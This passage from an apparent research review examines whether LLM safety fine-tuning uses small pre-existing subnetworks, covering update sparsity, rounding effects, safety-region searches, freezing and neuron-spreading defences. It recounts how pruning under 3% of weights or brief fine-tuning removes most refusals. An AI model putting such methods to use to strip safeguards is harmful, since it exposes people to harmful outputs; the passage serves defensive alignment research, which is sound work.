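Zhao and colleagues found that masks trained from different random starting points performed about equally well on the same task but differed from each other. Masks for similar tasks also tended to be dissimilar. This is evidence against the idea that a mask uncovers a part of the network that was already there, since repeated searches should then find the same part.

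To compare masks for two tasks, they started both from the same initial mask and calculated

s = (entries on which the trained masks differ) / (entries changed for task 1 + entries changed for task 2)

The result, s, is 0 if training made identical changes for both tasks and 1 if the tasks shared no changes. If training changed 100 entries for each task and 10 of the changes were the same, the masks would differ on 180 entries and s would be 0.9. The masks differed more in BERT's higher layers than in its lower ones, which fits other evidence that the higher layers are more task-specific.

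The subset sums suggest one reason many masks can work. With the five values above, 0.62 − 0.35 gives 0.27, which is also close to the target of 0.30, yet this subset shares only one value with the exact solution. A network with many interchangeable parts could similarly contain many adequate combinations, none of which existed as a unit before training selected it. Another explanation is that pretraining produces several copies of the same mechanism. In that case the capability was already there, but no single subnetwork would be solely responsible for it.

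Some of the disagreement between masks is sampling noise. *What Should We Freeze?* measured how consistently different scores select weights to freeze, using two separate samples of text. Overlap was the number of weights selected with both samples divided by the number selected with at least one. As the samples grew from 8 blocks of text to 512, the overlap rose from 0.66 to 0.93 for one score and from 0.44 to 0.76 for another, compared with about 0.21 for random selections. Small samples can therefore make selections look more arbitrary than they are, though the second score remained fairly inconsistent even with 512 blocks.

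*Less is MoE* (2026) compared which internal dimensions a pruning method kept for eight tests. The overlap was largest for related tests, at 69.6% for two Chinese-language exams, 66.5% for two programming tests and 65.3% for two mathematics tests. The other pairs overlapped by about 54–64%. Random selections would also overlap, by an amount that depends on how much the method keeps, so the differences between pairs are more informative than the percentages. These differences suggest that related tasks rely on somewhat more similar parts of the network, but the effect is modest.

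*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared two closely related tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and of business reviews, and found that they shared only 8–45% of their most important components across four models. Yet training on either task improved performance on the other. In Llama 2, training on film reviews improved performance on business reviews by 89%, although the overlap was just 8%. A model can evidently transfer a skill between two tasks even when the method used to find important components identifies mostly different ones for each. Two refusal masks with few neurons in common could likewise draw on the same underlying ability, so low overlap between them would be stronger evidence against a unique subnetwork than against the capability claim.

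## How much of the network does alignment training change?

The masking experiments show what switching connections off can achieve, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning does anything similar. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by comparing weights before and after training in a range of open models. It found that reinforcement learning and preference training left most weights unchanged, which seems to support the selection account.

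### Counting the weights that change

If a model has n weights and training changes c of them, the sparsity of the update is 1 − c/n. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. The last column of the table uses a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

| Model | Training method | Weights unchanged | Unchanged, smaller tolerance |
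| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

KTO, like DPO, learns from a fixed set of judged answers, while PPO, GRPO and PRIME are reinforcement learning algorithms. Across the ten models in the main comparison, 68.5–96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

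The number of weights that changed depended more on the training text than on the type of algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised learning to train a model on its own correct answers, about 91% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the model made almost no difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged without the penalty and 69.8% with it.

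Almost every layer, and almost every weight matrix within a layer, had a similar share of changed weights. The main exception was the normalisation parameters, which hardly changed.

The updates also had nearly full rank, at 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix spans, and it can be high even when an update is sparse. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its entries but gives an update of full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training changes a minority of the weights, but that these changes span almost every available direction.

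*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows why such figures are hard to interpret. By a similar count, a table of random numbers has 99.6% of the maximum rank, and rounding errors can add many weak directions to an update. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with public weights from each stage of training, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce.

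Altaf also ran DPO after randomly swapping the preferred and dispreferred answers in half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The resulting model chose the better answer 51% of the time, compared with 65% after normal DPO. Yet the two updates were the same size and spread over directions in almost the same way, so we can infer very little from these properties about what a model has learned.

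### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to match full training. They trained a model normally and noted which weights had changed. They then returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, but froze all the other weights. The second model scored slightly higher than the first, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on a set of reasoning tests after DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics after PRIME.

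The two models also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% matching after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. Much of this agreement was guaranteed, because any weight that did not change in the first run was frozen in the second. If these runs left about as many weights unchanged as the published models did (81% and 77%), roughly two-thirds of the changed weights matched after DPO and three-fifths after PRIME. All the weights matched when Mukherjee and colleagues raised the tolerance to 0.0001. But the learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would typically need about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

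The experiment still shows that training can work without the small changes to the other weights. But the model may need the weights themselves, because they kept their pretrained values and took part in every calculation.

If pretraining determined which weights later training would change, separate runs should change the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run were also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When they varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, the overlap was 59.1% of the weights changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. The runs overlapped much more than chance would predict, but even when only the seed differed, about 40% of the weights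 changed in each run were not changed in the other.

### How rounding hides small changes

These models all store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is precise to two or three significant decimal digits. For a weight whose size is between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹, neighbouring stored values are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. A weight of 0.02 is between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. The nearest values the format can store are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014.

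Suppose a weight starts at 0.02002 and each training step moves it by 0.000001. The weight has to move about 0.00006, half the gap to the next representable value, before it rounds to a different value. That takes about 60 steps in the same direction. These numbers are realistic for Qwen3-8B, in which most weights are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size and most single-step updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, according to *AuroraRL* (2026).

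Whether the first 59 steps accumulate depends on how the training software stores the weights. If it keeps them only in bfloat16, the weight rounds back to its starting value after each step and never changes. More often, the software keeps a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing between values, and rounds a second copy to bfloat16 for the model's calculations. The small steps then add up in the master copy until the rounded weight changes.

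Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, which they trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

Part of the explanation is Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight usually moves by about the learning rate or less, however large its gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003. At that rate, one step is usually too small to change the stored value of a weight larger than about 0.0008, and 95–98% of the weights in these models were larger than that. Supervised training typically uses higher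 learning rates, which helps to explain why its updates look denser.

The number format has a dramatic effect on the count. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained a model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning and measured how many of them changed at each update in four formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
| --- | --- |
| float32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
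| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

For training entirely in float32, Miahi and Belilovsky rely on an experiment in *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the same training in float32, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse at all. What these models learned therefore did not depend on leaving most of the weights unchanged.

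Supervised training can lose small updates in the same way. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned robot-control models on demonstrations. Without an fp32 master copy of the weights, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates at every check. With one, at most 0.2% of the weights in the smaller model stayed the same from one step to the next. Adding the master copy raised one model's success rate from 89.0% to 97.7%. In an early round of Altaf's fine-tuning runs, the storage format kept 77–98% of the weights from ever changing.

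### The case for a real bias

Rounding may not fully explain why the updates look sparse. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning changes certain parts of the weight matrices more than others, and that rounding makes this uneven pattern look like sparsity.

Zhu and colleagues first corrected the measurement by using a tolerance proportional to each weight, which detects any change in its stored value. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can miss real changes in weights below about 0.002, because their stored values are less than 0.00001 apart. This is why the smaller tolerance lowered some of Mukherjee and colleagues' figures so much. With the proportional tolerance, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more weights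 unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, although many of its figures are lower than before.

Their argument for a bias starts from the master copy of the weights, where common training software adds up small steps in float32. If training kept pushing a weight in one direction, the change would eventually show. A weight that still looks the same after thousands of steps can't have moved far overall, and rounding alone doesn't explain why.

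Some of the steps may cancel out. If the weight of 0.02 moved up or down at random by 0.000001 each time, its typical distance from the start would grow with the square root of the number of steps. It would need about 3,700 steps, rather than 60, to move 0.00006. Many weights could therefore look unchanged for a long time even if training doesn't target particular parts of the network.

Zhu and colleagues' main evidence is that the changes fall in similar places across runs. They compared five models that different developers trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. In the weight matrices of one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

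However, the chance figure assumes that every weight in a table is equally likely to show a change. Small weights have more closely spaced stored values, so an update of a given size is more likely to change them. Because all five runs started from the same weights, the same small weights would tend to change in each run, and some of the overlap would appear even if training applied equal updates to every weight. The stripes are harder to explain this way, unless small weights also tend to share rows and columns.

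In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of the network without changing its function, and the overlap disappeared. They take this as evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so rounding could produce the same result. A better test would take weights of similar size and compare their float32 changes across several runs.

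Even if the bias is real, it concerns where the changes occur more than what they are. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, compared pairs of models trained from the same starting model in separate reinforcement learning runs and found that the two updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Altaf found a cosine similarity of only 0.084 between two DPO updates from different seeds and partly different data. Separate runs can evidently change many of the same weights in quite different ways, so it is unlikely that they are all uncovering the same ready-made solution.

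### Sparsity as training proceeds

Sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, can rise or fall during training, depending on which weights researchers compare. From one step to the next, it tends to rise or stay level. In the 30-billion-weight model that Hu and colleagues studied, the share of bfloat16 weights that changed at each step fell from about 0.75% at the start to below 0.56% by the eighth step. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, sparsity was lower while the learning rate increased over the first 20 steps, then recovered and settled at about 99–99.5%.

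As training continues, more weights cross a rounding boundary, so more of them differ from the starting model. Wu and colleagues found this during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues found it too, and the rows and columns of the weight matrices that changed most early on remained the most changed later.

Training steps change many of the same weights repeatedly, so the total share of weights changed grows more slowly than it would if each step changed a random set. By the tenth step in Hu and colleagues' run, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed in a step had already changed in an earlier one. If every step instead changed a new random 0.6% of the weights, 45% would have changed at least once after 100 steps and 91% after 400.

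It is unclear how far this would go with enough training. In one PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell and then levelled off near 80%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. But one model that Zhu and colleagues measured, trained for over 3,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, had only 38.4% unchanged. Three others from the same starting model, trained only on mathematics or code, had 45.5–53.8%. A single sparsity figure therefore partly reflects when and how the developers trained the model.

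### Why a sparse update is not a selected subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues use "subnetwork" for the set of weights that training changes, not for what remains after masking. They point out that a sparse update doesn't make the resulting model sparse. If DPO changes 19% of an 8-billion-weight model, the other 6.5 billion weights still contribute to every answer. These experiments give no evidence that the changed 19% would work without them.

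The changes are also too small for a mask, which would set every changed weight to zero. In OLMo 2 1B, DPO changed about 61% of the weights. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, setting even the smallest 61% of them to zero would produce an update more than a third as large as the matrix (measuring size by the square root of the sum of squares). Altaf found that the actual update was less than 0.5% as large as the matrix. Preference training made small changes to many of this model's weights and cannot have worked mainly by switching them off.

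The sparsity results also give little support to the locality claim. Even 5% of an 8-billion-weight model is 400 million weights, and the changes are spread across nearly every layer. To find out whether a much smaller set is responsible for safe behaviour, researchers need methods that locate the weights safety depends on, not just the weights that changed.

The size of an update is a poor measure of how much it changes the model's computation, so the small size of these updates is only weak evidence for the capability claim that they add nothing new. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to about 5%, whereas the real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

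None of these studies isolates safety training. Most of the reinforcement learning runs were on mathematics or programming, and the preference data covered general helpfulness. Much safety training is also supervised, and supervised updates are usually dense. In OLMo 2 1B, the supervised stage produced an update 9.8% as large as the weights, about twenty times the size of the update from either later stage. The Olmo 3 model that Latif and colleagues tested belongs to the same family, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for its entire drop in harmful answers. If the two models' training was similar, most of the gain in safety came from the stage that changed nearly all the weights.

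## Is there one safety subnetwork to be found?

To find the parts of a network that safe behaviour depends on, researchers usually score the weights, neurons or layers of a finished chat model by their importance to safety, and call the highest-scoring ones a safety region. If the locality claim is right, this region should be small, different searches should find the same one, and protecting it should preserve safe behaviour.

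### A small region

The first strong evidence for locality came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and gave each weight w the score

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w| over a set of examples

where L is the negative log-probability of a given answer. The score estimates how much L would change if w became zero. For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2, the estimated change is 0.1. Wei and colleagues calculated one set of scores from harmful requests followed by refusals, and another from ordinary instructions followed by helpful answers.

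The weights with the highest safety scores mattered for almost everything. Removing them stopped the refusals, but it also cut the smaller model's average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would give. This makes sense, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful. Wei and colleagues therefore selected only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions, which made up less than 3% of the model. Without them, the model refused almost none of the harmful requests, but its average accuracy stayed above 50%.

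Output directions showed a similar pattern to individual weights. Of the 4,096 independent directions in a weight matrix, fewer than 100 were both critical to safety and at right angles to those most important for ordinary instructions. In one version of this experiment, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests but still had 58% accuracy.

Refusal therefore depends on parts of the network that the model mostly doesn't need for other tasks. But this is weaker evidence that safety as a whole requires only a small part of the model. Three percent of the model is still about 200 million weights, and the method excludes any weight important for both safety and general ability, which may include the weights that help recognise harm. Wei and colleagues also trained probes on the model's 1,024 attention heads. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful requests from harmless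 ones with over 95% accuracy, so information about harm was evidently available in many parts of the model.

Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores made the model more resistant to some attempts to get around its training. This gives the selection account some support, because a mask can apparently improve safety by removing connections that work against it. However, the effect was small, and the model had already had extensive safety training.

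### Does protecting the region protect safety?

Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals. If safety depended only on a small region, freezing that region should prevent this. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest of the 7-billion-weight model on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary examples. With nothing frozen, the model failed to refuse 53% of harmful requests after 10 examples, 91% after 50 and 94% after 100. With two-thirds of its weights frozen, the figures were 23%, 85% and 89%.

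Wei and colleagues suggest that further training creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The earlier worked example shows how this could happen. After the harm weight changes to −6, a harmful request scores 2 − 6 + 3 = −1, so the model refuses. Suppose training then freezes the harm weight but raises the request weight from 2 to 4. The score becomes 4 − 6 + 3 = 1, so the model complies even though the weight responsible for safety has not changed.

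Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, report much better protection. They score each weight by

|σ · ∂S/∂w|

where S is the average safety rating that a second model gives to the first model's answers to harmful requests. The factor σ is a standard deviation calculated from the model's weights, which serves as an estimate of how far training is likely to move w. They then trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and froze the other 90%. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful answers on one benchmark, before and after it learned three ordinary tasks.

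| Task learned | Before | After training the lowest-scoring 10% | After training a random 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying news | 15.0% | 15.8% | 25.4% |
| Answering medical questions | 15.0% | 16.1% | 24.1% |
| School mathematics | 15.0% | 15.6% | 26.1% |

The model learned the tasks about equally well either way. Its accuracy on news, for example, rose from 78.0% to 90.5% with the lowest-scoring weights and to 89.8% with random ones. With Qi and colleagues' method, harmful answers rose by at most 2 points across the three models and two safety benchmarks they used.

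Both versions froze 90% of the weights, so the difference must come from which weights were trained. But this does not show that freezing a small region is enough to preserve safety. Training a random 10% of the weights also leaves about nine-tenths of the most critical weights frozen, yet harmful answers rose by 9 to 11 points. The method seems to work by limiting training to weights whose changes hardly affect safety, rather than by protecting a few weights where safety is stored.

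The two groups' scores also measure different things, which may partly explain why their results differ. Wei and colleagues' score estimates the effect of removing a weight, while Qi and colleagues' estimates the effect of moving it by a typical amount. Suppose one weight is 0.5 with a gradient of 1, and another is 0.001 with a gradient of 100. Removing the first has an estimated effect of 0.5 and removing the second only 0.1, so Wei and colleagues' method would freeze the first before the second. But if training moves each weight by 0.01, the estimated effects are 0.01 and 1, so freezing the first weight and training the second would do almost nothing to protect safety.

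Qi and colleagues also froze more of the model and probably set an easier test. In their experiments, training random weights raised harmful answers by about ten points on this benchmark, whereas unprotected training in Wei and colleagues' experiments removed most refusals. The models, training data and ways of judging answers differed too. The results are therefore compatible. Training only carefully chosen weights can preserve safety during some kinds of further training, but freezing the weights that refusals currently depend on may not be enough. Li and Kim's freezing experiments, which prevented only part of the damage, are consistent with this.

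Qi and colleagues also used their scores to add safety. They trained only the top-scoring 1% of weights in the base version of Llama 3 8B on safe answers. After 100 steps, harmful answers fell from 41.2% to below 10%, whereas training a random 1% left them above 30%. Training a small, well-chosen part of the network can therefore make a model much safer. This supports a limited version of the locality claim, although ordinary safety fine-tuning can change every weight and may not work through the same 1%.

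### Do different searches find the same region?

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a true safety region should not depend on which harmful requests researchers use to find it. They tested whether this holds for four published methods, which look for safety regions made of individual weights, neurons, weights in a low-rank update, or whole layers. They ran each of the first three methods on ten datasets, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a larger collection covering many kinds of harm.

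To compare ten regions R₁ to R₁₀, they calculated the intersection over union:

IoU = (number of parts in all ten regions) / (number of parts in at least one region)

The result is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if nothing belongs to all ten. Li and colleagues then used the same methods to find the parts that matter for ordinary instructions, removed these from each safety region and measured the overlap again. The table gives the ranges across models and settings.

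| Parts of the region | Overlap | Overlap without the useful parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, scored by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, scored by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a low-rank update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The first row uses the same score as Wei and colleagues. Before useful parts were removed, most overlaps were between 0.28 and 0.72. The exception, 0.01, came from a low-rank update to a Mistral model. Low overlap is harder to interpret for these updates because many different pairs of tables B and A have the same product BA, so two runs could make the same change to the model but store it in different numbers.

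An overlap of 0.29 sounds low, but with ten regions it can hide a substantial common core. The following calculation is not in Li and colleagues' study. Let all ten regions be the same size, and let c be the share of each region that belongs to all ten. If no other weight belongs to more than one region, then

c / (c + 10(1 − c)) = 0.29, so c ≈ 0.80.

At the other extreme, every weight outside the core belongs to nine of the ten regions. The union is then much smaller, and

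c / (c + 10(1 − c)/9) = 0.29, so c ≈ 0.31.

The common core therefore makes up between 31% and 80% of each region, depending on how the remaining weights overlap, and the rest of each region varies with the data. The figure of 0.29 comes from regions that each contain 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B Chat. The chance that a given weight falls in ten random regions of that size is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, so ten random regions would almost certainly have no common core.

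But a recurring core may have little to do with safety. Some weights are large or receive large inputs on almost any text, and these scores tend to rank such weights highly whatever the task. This would explain why the score based on a layer's output had the highest overlap, and why that overlap fell by about half when Li and colleagues removed the useful weights. In the example with 1% regions, removing the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18.

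An overlap of 0.18 is still far above chance, so some weights were consistently important for refusals without ranking near the top for ordinary instructions. These could simply be the weights that produce a stock refusal, since the searches for individual weights paired a short refusal with every harmful request but with none of the ordinary instructions. Running the same search on refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question that is too vague to answer, would help test this. If the same weights appeared, they would be involved in refusal in general rather than specific to safety.

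The choice of requests affected the rest of each region. In a test on neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time. Adding the last of the nine similar samples reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, while then adding the original dataset, whose requests differed slightly in meaning, reduced it by 23.7%. They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For the methods that score individual weights, datasets with more similar meanings tended to give more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

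Some of the variation is probably noise, because each search for individual weights used only 128 examples. *What Should We Freeze?* found, for a related problem, that repeated selections agree more when the samples are larger. Noise matters most near the cut-off, where a tiny change in score can move a weight in or out of the region. But the correlation with meaning suggests that different kinds of harmful request also depend on partly different weights.

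The method for finding safety layers has two stages, and Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first. That stage compares a model's activations on harmful and ordinary requests, layer by layer. On all ten datasets, the activations began to diverge in roughly the same middle layers. The second stage is meant to locate the safety layers exactly by scaling the weights in a range of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests. The original evaluation code was not available, so Li and colleagues counted refusals in two ways, with keywords and with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither count matched the published one for the unmodified Llama 2 model.

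When they repeated the second stage with three sets of harmless requests, the effect peaked in different places. In Llama 2 it peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, and in Llama 3 at layer 13, 16 or 28. The models seem to start separating harmful from harmless requests at a consistent depth, but this doesn't make those layers a self-contained safety mechanism.

### Looking for safety in directions

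If fine-tuning stores safety in combinations of many weights, a region made of individual weights or neurons could be the wrong thing to look for. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such combinations in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they took the weight changes between the base and chat versions, and the changes from fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers. They then used a standard decomposition to rank the directions in each set of changes by how much of its total size each direction accounted for. The top-ranked directions form a subspace, which may or may not be specific to safety.

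Let U be a matrix whose columns are these leading directions. For a later update Δ, the projection UUᵀΔ is the part of Δ that lies in the subspace, and Δ − UUᵀΔ is the part outside it. For example, if Δ were (3, 4) and the subspace were the first axis, the two parts would be (3, 0) and (0, 4). The part inside the subspace would account for 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length.

Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers, then applied only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should capture more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. Their two controls were directions picked at random from the original alignment or safety update, and the leading directions of a table of random numbers.

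The safety subspace retained about the same share of the harmful and mathematical updates, and no more than the controls did. The leading directions affected behaviour more than random directions did, but this was true for both mathematics and harmfulness. Keeping more of the mathematical update along them improved the model's mathematics, and keeping more of the harmful update along them made it more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to training in these directions.

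Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmfulness while keeping the improvement in mathematics. Training raised the accuracy of the Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they kept only half of the directions, accuracy was 75–76% and harmfulness 1.46–1.60, depending on how they chose the directions. Removing the other half eliminated most of the improvement in mathematics along with much of the added harmfulness.

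Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading directions of different updates directly. The harmful update generally overlapped more with the mathematical update than with the alignment update, even though alignment and harmful training might be expected to act on the same directions because they have opposite effects on safety. For models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between the safety update and the mathematical one. The results were similar when the researchers used only DPO for the safety training, and no individual layer separated safety from general learning.

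Activations gave no clearer separation. Two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with mathematical prompts. This is compatible with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who controlled refusal with a single direction. A direction can have a large effect on behaviour while accounting for little of the total variation in activations, so a comparison of the main directions could miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues' results therefore count against a large subspace devoted to safety but are consistent with a narrow refusal signal.

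Ponkshe and colleagues' weight results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues for a similar reason. Wei and colleagues searched specifically for directions that refusals used and ordinary answers did not, and found some. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether later training, harmful or useful, would change the weights along the main directions of an earlier safety update. A model's refusals may currently depend on a separable part of it, even though safety training, and any training that undoes it, acts along the same sensitive directions as other training.

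### Training can spread safety over more neurons

When a model does rely on a small safety region, the cause may be how developers trained it. Ordinary safety training rewards a refusal whether it depends on a thousand neurons or a million, so it creates no particular pressure for the model to develop a backup. Several groups have therefore trained models to refuse even when the neurons that refusal normally depends on are switched off.

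In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identified a model's safety neurons, then gradually switched them off while continuing preference training on the rest of the network. At the end, they switched the original neurons back on. To test the result, they searched for safety neurons again in the newly trained model and measured how harmful its answers became without the newly identified ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.81 before the extra training to 0.11 afterwards for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 0.71 to 0.23 for Gemma 2 2B.

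In the Gemma controls, the same preference training gave a score of 0.52 with no neurons switched off and 0.50 with random neurons switched off instead of safety neurons. Additional safety training therefore helped somewhat, but most of the improvement depended on switching off the safety neurons during training. Removing three times as many neurons in the final test raised the score only from 0.23 to 0.27. The models also became less dependent on a single refusal direction. Erasing that direction from Gemma gave a harmfulness score of 0.80 before the training and 0.08 afterwards.

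In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for ten models. During training, they switched off safety neurons only on harmful requests, and used harmless requests to keep each model's normal answers close to the original's. They then tested the models by removing safety neurons that a different method had identified after training. The original models gave harmful answers to between 80 and 279 of 313 requests, and the retrained models to between 1 and 44.

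Their comparison with an earlier defence, SafeNeuron, suggests why the neurons have to be unavailable during training. SafeNeuron freezes the safety neurons, but they still take part in every calculation, so the model can keep relying on them. With its safety neurons removed, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave 261 harmful answers in its original form, 142 after ordinary preference training, 54 after SafeNeuron and 1 after Mask2Shield. However, spreading safety out can make a model worse at other tasks. Gemma 7B's score on school mathematics fell from 33.2% to 26.5% after Mask2Shield.

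As the model learns to refuse without one set of neurons, it could come to rely on another small set. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the search throughout training. They regularly fit a simple classifier to the activations in each layer, switch off the neurons that contribute most to recognising harm, and train the model to refuse without them. If other neurons take over this role, they switch those off next. They report that harmful answers fell to nearly zero in three language models, including when they removed safety neurons.

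None of these experiments directly measures how widely a model's safety is distributed, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge. A retrained model might refuse more strongly overall, or depend on a small set of neurons that current methods miss. One of Ying and colleagues' tests makes such a set less likely, at least in one Llama model with a billion weights. As they removed more of its neurons, starting with those that had the highest safety scores, harmful answers stayed below 6%. With 10% removed, the model no longer produced coherent text.

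These results suggest that a small safety region is a feature of particular models rather than an essential part of safety fine-tuning. Two models can refuse equally well even if only one depends heavily on a few neurons. The concentration in current chat models may come from ordinary safety training, or it may partly predate that training, since Yu and colleagues also found neurons critical for refusal in base models.

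### Where a function is and where to change it

Even if researchers could reliably identify a safety region, that would not show that fine-tuning had acted there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in research on facts, where locating a fact in a model did not reliably show where best to edit it. Methods for editing a model's knowledge often assume that it does. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts that it knew.

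To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name of the building reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

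If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.4, the effect would be about 0.43. Layers with a large effect carry much of the information needed to recall the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and measured success by how close each edit came to the greatest possible increase in that answer's probability. A fact's location, as measured by tracing, was a poor guide to where edits would work, since the tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variation in success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. In layer 6, where edits worked very well, success was slightly lower for facts with larger tracing effects there.

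Many facts appeared to be stored outside the range of layers that researchers usually edit, yet edits within that range still worked. Such edits don't have to erase the original information, because a later layer can override information from an earlier one, and an earlier layer can change what reaches a later one. Lee and colleagues studied a similar case, in which DPO suppressed toxic neurons through changes in earlier layers.

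These figures need not carry over to safety, because facts and refusals are different and causal tracing is only one way of locating a function. Hase and colleagues also found that the tracing effect did help to predict editing success when they changed the task so that the model had to recover the correct answer from a noisy prompt, as in causal tracing, although the choice of layer still mattered much more. Knowing where a function is located seems to help more with editing when the method used to locate it resembles the change researchers want to make. That may be why Qi and colleagues' score, which estimates how sensitive safety is to small changes in a weight, worked well for choosing weights to train, while a score based on removing weights worked poorly for choosing which ones to freeze.

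## Was the safe behaviour there before fine-tuning?

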